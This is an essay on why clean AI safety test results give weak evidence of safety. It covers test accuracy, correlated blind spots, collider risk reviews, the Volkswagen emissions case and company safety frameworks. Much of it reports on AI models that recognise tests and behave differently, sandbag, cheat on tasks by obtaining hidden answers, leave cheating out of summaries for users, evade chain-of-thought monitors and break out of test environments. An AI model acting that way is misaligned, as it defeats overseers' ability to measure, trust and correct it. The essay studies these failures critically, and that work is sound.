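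The detection probability, d, matters far more here than the false-alarm rate. Eliminating false alarms would only reduce the 1.2 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The detection probability is also the hardest number to find. Measuring it directly would require a collection of systems known to be dangerous, so that testers could count how many they caught. Researchers can train models with flaws hidden in them on purpose and ask testers to find them, which gives a detection probability for flaws of that kind. But nobody has a collection of systems that could end human control, and it would be reckless to build one.

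A company can therefore report a clean result accurately even when no one knows whether it belongs in the first or last row of the table. An official who treats the result as strong evidence is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that d is high.

Clean results also do little to settle disagreements about extinction. Suppose one official puts the risk at 50 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, and both accept that the test has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real danger and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the first should lower their estimate to about 36 per cent and the second to about 0.06 per cent. They would still want very different policies.

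A clean result can show that danger is very unlikely only if the tests are extremely accurate. For it to lower the chance of danger from 10 per cent to one in a million, with the same false-alarm rate, the tests could miss only about eight of every million dangerous systems. None of the methods described so far has been shown to be nearly that accurate.

### Why more tests may add little

Running more tests can reduce the chance of missing a dangerous system. Five tests that each catch half of dangerous systems would together miss only about 3 per cent of them (0.5⁵), provided that the tests fail independently. This means that a dangerous system that gets past one test must be just as likely as any other dangerous system to be caught by the rest.

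Safety tests often share weaknesses. The same team may write them all from the same list of dangers, or run them with the same poor scaffolding. A model that recognises the style of one test may recognise the rest. Suppose five tests would have a 3 per cent chance of all missing a dangerous system if they failed independently. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of a blind spot that defeats all five at once, the chance of missing the system rises to 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.03), or about 22 per cent.

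If tests of the same kind share a blind spot that hides 20 per cent of dangerous systems, even a hundred of them would miss at least that 20 per cent. A long list of clean results in a system card may therefore be only slightly better evidence than a short one. Adding one test that works differently could provide more evidence than adding dozens of similar ones.

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Software can be made safer by having separate teams write the same program, so that a mistake in one version does not bring down the whole system. This works best if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that independence was a doubtful assumption, and that experiments could not justify it at the extremely low failure rates where people wanted to use it.

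### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose testers give a model n opportunities to switch off a monitoring tool, and it never does. If its true failure rate, meaning how often it switches the tool off, were q, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

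After 300 clean trials, the model could still fail up to 1 per cent of the time. At that rate, if it had 100,000 similar opportunities a day in use, it could switch off the tool 1,000 times a day. The true rate might be zero, but the trials do not show that.

Showing by testing that a system has a very low failure rate takes impractically long. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their earlier work began with safety-critical systems that had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 340,000 years on one computer. With a thousand identical computers, it would still take more than three centuries.

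Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that requirements for ultrahigh dependability were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and even more often at or beyond the limit of what they could demonstrate. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year. They also found that models predicting how reliability improves as engineers find and fix bugs did not avoid the need for excessive testing. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability soundly before software went into operation.

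A good record in use is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Someone who knows nothing about a system's failure rate might treat every rate as equally likely. After a year without a failure, that person should still put the chance of a failure in the next year at about one half.

Engineers approve safety-critical software by combining tests with knowledge of the design. They can read the code and work out what it should do. Developers have much less of this knowledge about an AI model, because training produces abilities that nobody programmed. The safety argument for an AI model therefore has to rely more on tests than the argument for an aircraft does.

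The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model might behave well in every trial because it had nothing to gain by misbehaving, then act differently when it had a realistic chance of escaping control. Running more trials without such a chance would not reveal this difference.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Developers could try to get past the limits of testing with a safety case, a broader argument that combines test results with facts about the model's training, its safeguards and the people monitoring it. They might conclude that the chance of a catastrophe is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why nobody should take such an estimate at face value.

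They point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

An expert report usually supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, that one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if this argument is flawed. The first part of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

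The same problem applies to the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, which has to show that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in ten million. If one such argument in a hundred were flawed, and a flawed one left a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the actual chance would be about one in 100,000, or 100 times the developer's target, despite an apparently flawless calculation. These inputs are again only illustrative.

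Arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

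Errors can be in the arithmetic, the model of the situation or the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a nuclear test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium, even though they understood the relevant physics and knew the stakes were high. An AI safety case could fail in the same way if it left a critical danger off its list.

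Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that uncertainty could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. This is generally true, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Another is that nothing could ever count as safe, because every argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, since both would have to fail. A third is that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

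The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument for safety fails. A bad argument for safety does not make a harmless thing dangerous. If there are good independent reasons to put this chance at one in a billion too, the correction to the original estimate disappears. Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little basis for choosing any value for particle colliders, their main example. The formula therefore cannot show that a collider is dangerous, but it does show that a tiny risk estimate depends on a judgement about P(X|not A) that the estimators may never have made.

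### How two laboratories assessed the risk of destroying the Earth

Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000. The machine smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that it might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that could turn whatever it touched into more of itself and, over many years, might consume the whole planet.

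*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes how this fear became public almost by accident. Readers of *Scientific American* wrote to ask whether RHIC could create black holes, and the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. He then raised the possibility of strangelets himself, but dismissed a disaster from them as implausible. Later advances in string theory undermined his reason for ruling out black holes.

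Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to write a report. Robert Jaffe, another of the four, called the safety question "absurd" and said the director felt he had to take it seriously because ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation.

The panel concluded in 1999 that theory ruled out a catastrophe. It also pointed out that cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei like those in the collider, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning a similar experiment, used a comparable argument about exploding stars to declare RHIC safe to run for 500 million years.

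Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, worked out that, under some of the panel's assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was no greater than about one in 10,000. In the first version of its report, the panel called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel refined its calculation to give a limit of one in 100,000, removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

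Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone equals 60,000 expected deaths, and the main CERN limit, two in 100 million, equals 120. The leader of the CERN group called this "absurd", but Kent asked whether the American government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the limits with British standards for nuclear waste, which, if applied consistently, would require a yearly extinction risk no higher than about one in a million billion.

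The Moon argument gives an upper limit on the risk, so it does not imply that 60,000 deaths were likely. Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current physics was right, but he objected that the limit could not justify the reassurance the scientists drew from it. An official who reads "we found no danger" as "the danger is very small" makes a similar mistake.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues offer a good defence in the revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, stressing that they relied mainly on theory, which gave several separate reasons why a dangerous strangelet should not form. A gap in the Moon argument did not make strangelets any more likely. Jaffe and his colleagues were probably right about the physics. But Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to get a new authorisation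 after the revision. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

In 2005 two researchers noticed another error. The cosmic-ray argument overlooked a selection effect, because only people whose planet has survived can count survivals. After correcting for this, they still found the risk to be below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the error did not reveal a danger. But RHIC had already been running for five years. Kent had also mistakenly doubled the panel's most worrying figure in his own paper, and he corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson queried it.

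Before starting the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's management similarly commissioned a new safety review from five physicists, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. Their paper, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimates that cosmic-ray collisions across the universe have already equalled 10³¹ LHC programmes, and finds "no basis for any conceivable threat".

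The review also addressed a difference between the collider and nature that the earlier CERN paper had considered for strangelets. A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would usually pass straight through the Earth, but one made in the LHC could move slowly enough to stay. The review argued that any such black hole should evaporate almost immediately. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun without destroying them. If black holes were somehow both stable and uncharged, those that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

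Ord and colleagues praised this kind of layered argument because a disaster would require several pieces of physics to be wrong, but they thought the review should not be the final word on safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the review's authors later spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than any reasonable estimate of the chance that the reasoning contains an error.

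AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists were. They have no well-tested theory of what an advanced model will do, and they have no equivalent of the Moon, where the same experiment has already happened naturally billions of times. The initial level of concern is also higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are "very far from tiny", although they come from imprecise expert judgement. Such estimates are worrying even without the correction from *Probing the Improbable*, but the correction becomes important when a developer claims to have reduced the risk almost to nothing.

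### When inability is good evidence of safety

Clean results can still be strong evidence that a weaker system is not dangerous. A model that loses track of a ten-step task cannot carry out a months-long plan to escape human control, whatever its goals. If it also fails many easier tasks by a wide margin, poor scaffolding is unlikely to be the reason. Deliberately failing a test convincingly also takes skill. Tests would probably detect danger in such a model, and it was unlikely to be dangerous in the first place, so officials can reasonably be reassured. Google DeepMind has used this kind of reasoning in a safety case.

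Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction as the end of a chain in which harm must begin, spread, defeat attempts to stop it and leave no way to recover. A model's inability to carry out one necessary step can be enough to reduce the risk from that route, but there may be other routes. For example, a test showing that a model cannot copy itself to outside computers would be reassuring about escape, but it would not show whether someone could steal the model.

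Clean results can also be informative about whether fairly capable models could be misused. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle rule out that a model would help amateur attackers, because a company has more expertise and better access to its model than amateurs do. The company loses this advantage if attackers obtain the model itself, and may never have it against a government with its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that the tests of 2024 were good enough to rule out help even to amateurs.

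The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to escape begins to weaken well before the model can do everything an escape would require. A model that has some skill at each part of a task might learn to combine the parts while working, even though it failed the whole task in the test. The argument weakens further when a model can recognise tests and underperform on purpose. Testers can try to recover a hidden ability by retraining the model on examples of the task, but they can't do this for a skill that no human has, because there are no examples.

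Once a model can plausibly do something dangerous, its developer has to show that it won't, and the evidence for that is much weaker. This change happens separately for each ability. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. After the attack, developers no longer have a good argument that models are unable to break out of a test environment, but they may still have one that models couldn't survive for long against people trying to shut them down, since nothing suggests that those agents could have.

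## AI systems that behave differently when tested

Many AI models can now detect when people are testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately fail a task it could have completed, which researchers call sandbagging.

This problem is most serious for loss of control. A system that would escape its developer's control if it could has a reason to hide this, since a bad result might lead the developer to retrain it or shut it down. A model that can help a novice make a virus usually has no such reason to hide that ability. A system would also have to be very capable to escape, and more capable models tend to be better at recognising tests. The detection probability could therefore be high for most flawed systems but close to zero for the few that could end human control, and trying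 the tests out on weaker models would not reveal the difference.

### How well models recognise tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues with introducing the term "evaluation awareness". In 2025, they showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The usual score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92.

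*EvalDetectBench* (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 models, most of them newer. The leading commercial models scored well above chance, and even the four open-source ones scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The models relied on different clues. On one set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often discounted signs of a test and focused on the work itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive. A tester who removes the clues that one model uses may therefore leave in clues that another model uses.

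These experiments raise the question of whether the model is being tested, which it might never consider while working. Developers therefore also count how often a model mentions a test unprompted in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes that model's rate as significantly higher than in earlier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of awareness of being tested than in GPT-6 Astra.

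All these counts are minimums because, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing this down.

Some of this awareness develops without anyone intending it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of OpenAI's model o3, which sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. During one stretch of training meant to improve o3's abilities, the rate of such remarks in alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, explains that this stretch came before any safety training and included no alignment scenarios. The rate stayed at zero in tests of ability, so o3 was not calling everything an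 alignment test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning by a model about how it will be graded or monitored. They suspect it helps models score well on many kinds of task. If so, more training of the same sort may keep producing it.

### Whether recognising a test improves behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still fail it, so frequent recognition of tests does not by itself make a good result worthless. The best evidence on whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested and then check whether its behaviour changes.

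Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were associated with recognising tests, then put the model in honeypots, which are scenarios designed to tempt a model to misbehave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that the altered model was more likely to misbehave in some of them, so its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising the test.

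OpenAI and Apollo edited a model's written reasoning and found that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often the model secretly broke its instructions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The two organisations had also trained models not to act covertly. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, and *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that some of the improvement came from that awareness.

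Other experiments found weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of models that anyone can download. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it did not. This is only a correlation, and the researchers doubt that awareness systematically influenced the outcomes. In one episode, the model considered refusing an instruction to pour something but poured it after deciding that the test probably required it to.

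An OpenAI study from November 2026 found that models can do worse in a test than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that they wrote about being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

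The likely explanation is that the models often misidentified the test's purpose. When a model correctly identified it as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When a model interpreted it as resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the test was still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use.

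Awareness of being tested can therefore bias a score in either direction, but this offers little reassurance about extinction risk. These models looked bad because they guessed wrong about what the tester wanted. A more capable model would presumably guess wrong less often, and one trying to pass would tend to choose whatever looked safe.

Safety training can also produce results that are hard to interpret. One of OpenAI's tests gave o3 a strong incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of the training described above and o3's release, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and metagaming in its written reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming. In another test, where o3 learned that a high score would block its release, sandbagging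 rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent over the same period.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also make a measurement unreliable by cheating. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of the task more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it obtained hidden material containing the expected answer.

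The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Evaluators can reasonably count a cheating attempt as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. They can also count it as a success, because the model might have managed the task honestly and because getting around the rules takes skill that is relevant to escaping control. Or they can leave it out, which seems neutral, but doing so removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

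METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the highest risk level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside evaluator had to rely partly on the company's evidence when its own measurement failed.

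When METR assessed Sol's alignment, it found the model's open cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected this behaviour and told METR, which suggested that the company would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

A later OpenAI model appears to misbehave less. In tests by the startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 per cent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Gray Swan's tests differ from METR's, so the result does not measure how much OpenAI's models have changed since June.

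METR argues that a low rate of visible cheating means little until someone shows that the developer would notice hidden misbehaviour. With that evidence, a low rate could be good news. Obtaining the evidence requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

### What developers do about it

The obvious response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them from the same point. If the new model needs a tool, such as a file search program, another model simulates the tool's response. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

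Models can recognize even these simulations from inconsistencies in the simulated responses. *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI would then have to keep improving its tests just to maintain how informative they are.

Anthropic also broadened its tests for Claude Opus 5.5, adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the best scores of any model so far on the company's main alignment test but acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

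Examining a model's internal activity could reduce the need to disguise tests. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in April 2026, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests and monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, the altered model cooperated more with human misuse but showed little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. It still misbehaved less than two earlier, unaltered Claude models.

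That is better evidence than an ordinary clean result because it gives some idea of how much the good behaviour depended on awareness. But it relies on the researchers finding the right patterns. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that methods for reading internal activity can detect a prompt's format instead of awareness. If researchers suppressed the wrong pattern, the model's behaviour would stay the same and they might wrongly conclude that awareness didn't matter.

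The third method is to read the model's written reasoning, in real use as well as in tests. Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found monitors that saw only Sol's actions significantly less reliable than those that read its reasoning. Sol often left cheating out of its summaries for users, even though it had described the behavior as cheating in its reasoning.

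OpenAI now monitors all training runs and tests of its most advanced models, along with internal use of Codex. Automated systems check the models' internal activity, reasoning and use of tools, and alert a person when something looks serious. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Such monitoring works even if a model can recognise every test, but it catches misbehaviour only after it has begun, which might be too late if the system can escape permanently.

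Reading a model's reasoning also works only while the reasoning is informative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the system card "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. On OpenAI's measure of that control, Sol scored 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent, according to Forkast. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag undetected and sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed.

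GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's card for the model. OpenAI stresses that it found this mostly by telling the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol in alignment tests. The first point is important because a model that can hide its behaviour when told to may not tend to do so otherwise. The second is weaker because researchers need readable reasoning to judge whether good behaviour in those tests is genuine.

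A developer could try to train away a model's awareness that it is being tested, but the model might only learn to stop mentioning it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising metagaming in the chain of thought could make metagaming harder to detect. METR praised OpenAI for not training against Sol's chain of thought.

### The comparison with Volkswagen

A product that could detect when it was being tested has fooled regulators before. In the United States, carmakers run most emissions tests themselves and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which certifies each model and repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. During a test, the car sits on rollers and follows a fixed driving routine that manufacturers know in advance.

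From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the standard emissions test and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the same cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency could not have caught this by repeating the test in its own laboratory, because the software would have recognised the test there too.

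Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem in 2014 by putting portable emissions equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, had commissioned the work without suspecting fraud. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. California and federal regulators pressed the company for more than a year and rejected its technical explanations. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

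The Volkswagen case supports testing AI models in conditions as close as possible to real use, and it shows why an outsider repeating a company's test may add very little. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, whereas nobody programmed o3 to recognise alignment tests. Investigators could find Volkswagen's code and the people responsible, and the company pleaded guilty to crimes in 2017. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in use, and penalties for lying would not make it disclose a difference it didn't know about.

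Road testing was also easier than its equivalent for AI would be. Volkswagen's software detected one laboratory routine and could not learn to recognise the new equipment, whereas a capable model might recognise a new test the first time it was given one. Regulators could also let the cars pollute while they measured the emissions, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to escape human control as a test.

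### What an official can infer from a clean alignment result

One of OpenAI's headline results for GPT-6 Astra came from a test informed by the Hugging Face attack. In the test, a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time, and OpenAI reports that Astra never did. An official could reasonably conclude that Astra behaves much better than Sol in similar situations. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider its findings on evaluation awareness.

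When a company reports that its model showed awareness of being tested, the most useful follow-up question is how the model behaved when researchers suppressed that awareness. If it behaved just as well, the clean result keeps much of its value, provided there is good reason to think the suppression worked. If it behaved worse, the worse figure is probably the better guide to real use. If nobody tried suppression, the result mainly shows how the model behaves when it may know it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. An official should treat such a result as missing rather than as a pass.

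A company's report that its model can tell when it is being tested is not evidence that the model is dangerous, and if a regulator punished companies for such reports, they would soon disclose less. Anthropic's handling of its own results is a better example for regulators to follow. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 achieved the company's best alignment scores yet, but Anthropic kept the estimate at "low" in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

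If a company's report doesn't mention whether the model recognised that it was being tested, the company may not have checked, or may have found that it did and left this out. Models from several developers have recognised tests, and OpenAI expects newer ones to be better at spotting artificial tests, so an official should assume that a capable new model can recognise at least some of its tests. Passing alignment tests would then be weak evidence about the risk of losing control of the model, however many scenarios the tests covered. A statement that the model never mentioned being tested would help only if the company also showed that the model's written reasoning was still a reliable guide to what it was doing. The EU's AI Office can demand that evidence before it accepts the result.

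## How companies choose, interpret and report their tests

Before telling officials that a model is safe, a developer chooses which dangers to test for and how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. It also sets the score that counts as dangerous, interprets unclear results and decides what to publish. It can even change its own rules. A company could make every one of these choices in its own favour without reporting a false number.

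### Which dangers companies test for

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. OpenAI gave priority to testing for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It gave lower priority to 21 of the 24 categories.

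The 21 include toxic content, inequality and environmental harm, which are unlikely routes to extinction, so the count overstates the gap for extinction risk. But they also include AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The framework called for research on this danger but not for systematic tests.

One of OpenAI's criteria for prioritising a danger was that it be measurable. This makes sense for a testing programme, but the dangers that are hardest to measure may then have no threshold, and officials could read a complete set of results and find nothing about them.

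In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticized five companies' frameworks more broadly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay, but the three speak only for themselves. They object that the companies list and guard against the dangers they can foresee, without estimating the total risk or the chance that they have missed something. In its policy at the time, Anthropic said that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but that the company did not understand this well enough to make commitments about it. In the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no untested danger posed a substantial risk.

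Collman and colleagues also found that the frameworks barely account for the possibility that tests miss a danger. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, describes protections for models "reaching" a dangerous level of ability, though this can only mean models that the company has assessed as reaching it. None of the five frameworks sets out a way to estimate the probabilities involved, whereas NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

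The essay argues that even if an AI company's estimate were little better than a guess, it would show outsiders what the company believes and let them dispute it. The essay assumes that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, and predicts that an honest estimate would make further development look reckless. Readers who disagree with this can still accept that a safety framework should state how often its tests might fail. The essay also credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with research on detecting misbehaviour. Its criticism of OpenAI was soon out of date, because it concerned a 2023 framework that the company replaced the month the essay was published.

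### Effort, thresholds and unclear results

Working harder to draw out a model's abilities can only make the model look more dangerous, so a developer that stops early saves money and gets a result that looks safer. The temptation to stop early grows when a bad result would have serious consequences for the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, said its earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals kept going. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Gallagher reports his account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies.

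Companies keep some discretion even when they set a clear threshold. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher responds that losing control is, if anything, a bigger worry with models that carry out tasks on their own. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent.

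At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees those decisions. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework allows the chief executive to release models with even more dangerous abilities, especially if other developers have done so. They also criticise it for "encouraging" the release of models with "Medium" ability to cause severe harm, as OpenAI did with o1. This criticism is weaker, because any threshold leaves some models below it. They conclude more broadly that the framework requires nothing of OpenAI, partly because it is voluntary. California can now fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so such promises are less voluntary than they were in 2025.

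Companies' safety rules can be unclear. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require that models with this rating also have safeguards against misalignment, and the company's safety report acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

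Under OpenAI's interpretation, a safeguard depends on an ability that the company says it cannot reliably measure. Lacking a good test then has the same practical effect as having a test that finds no such ability. Gallagher points out that no independent body could have settled the disagreement before the release.

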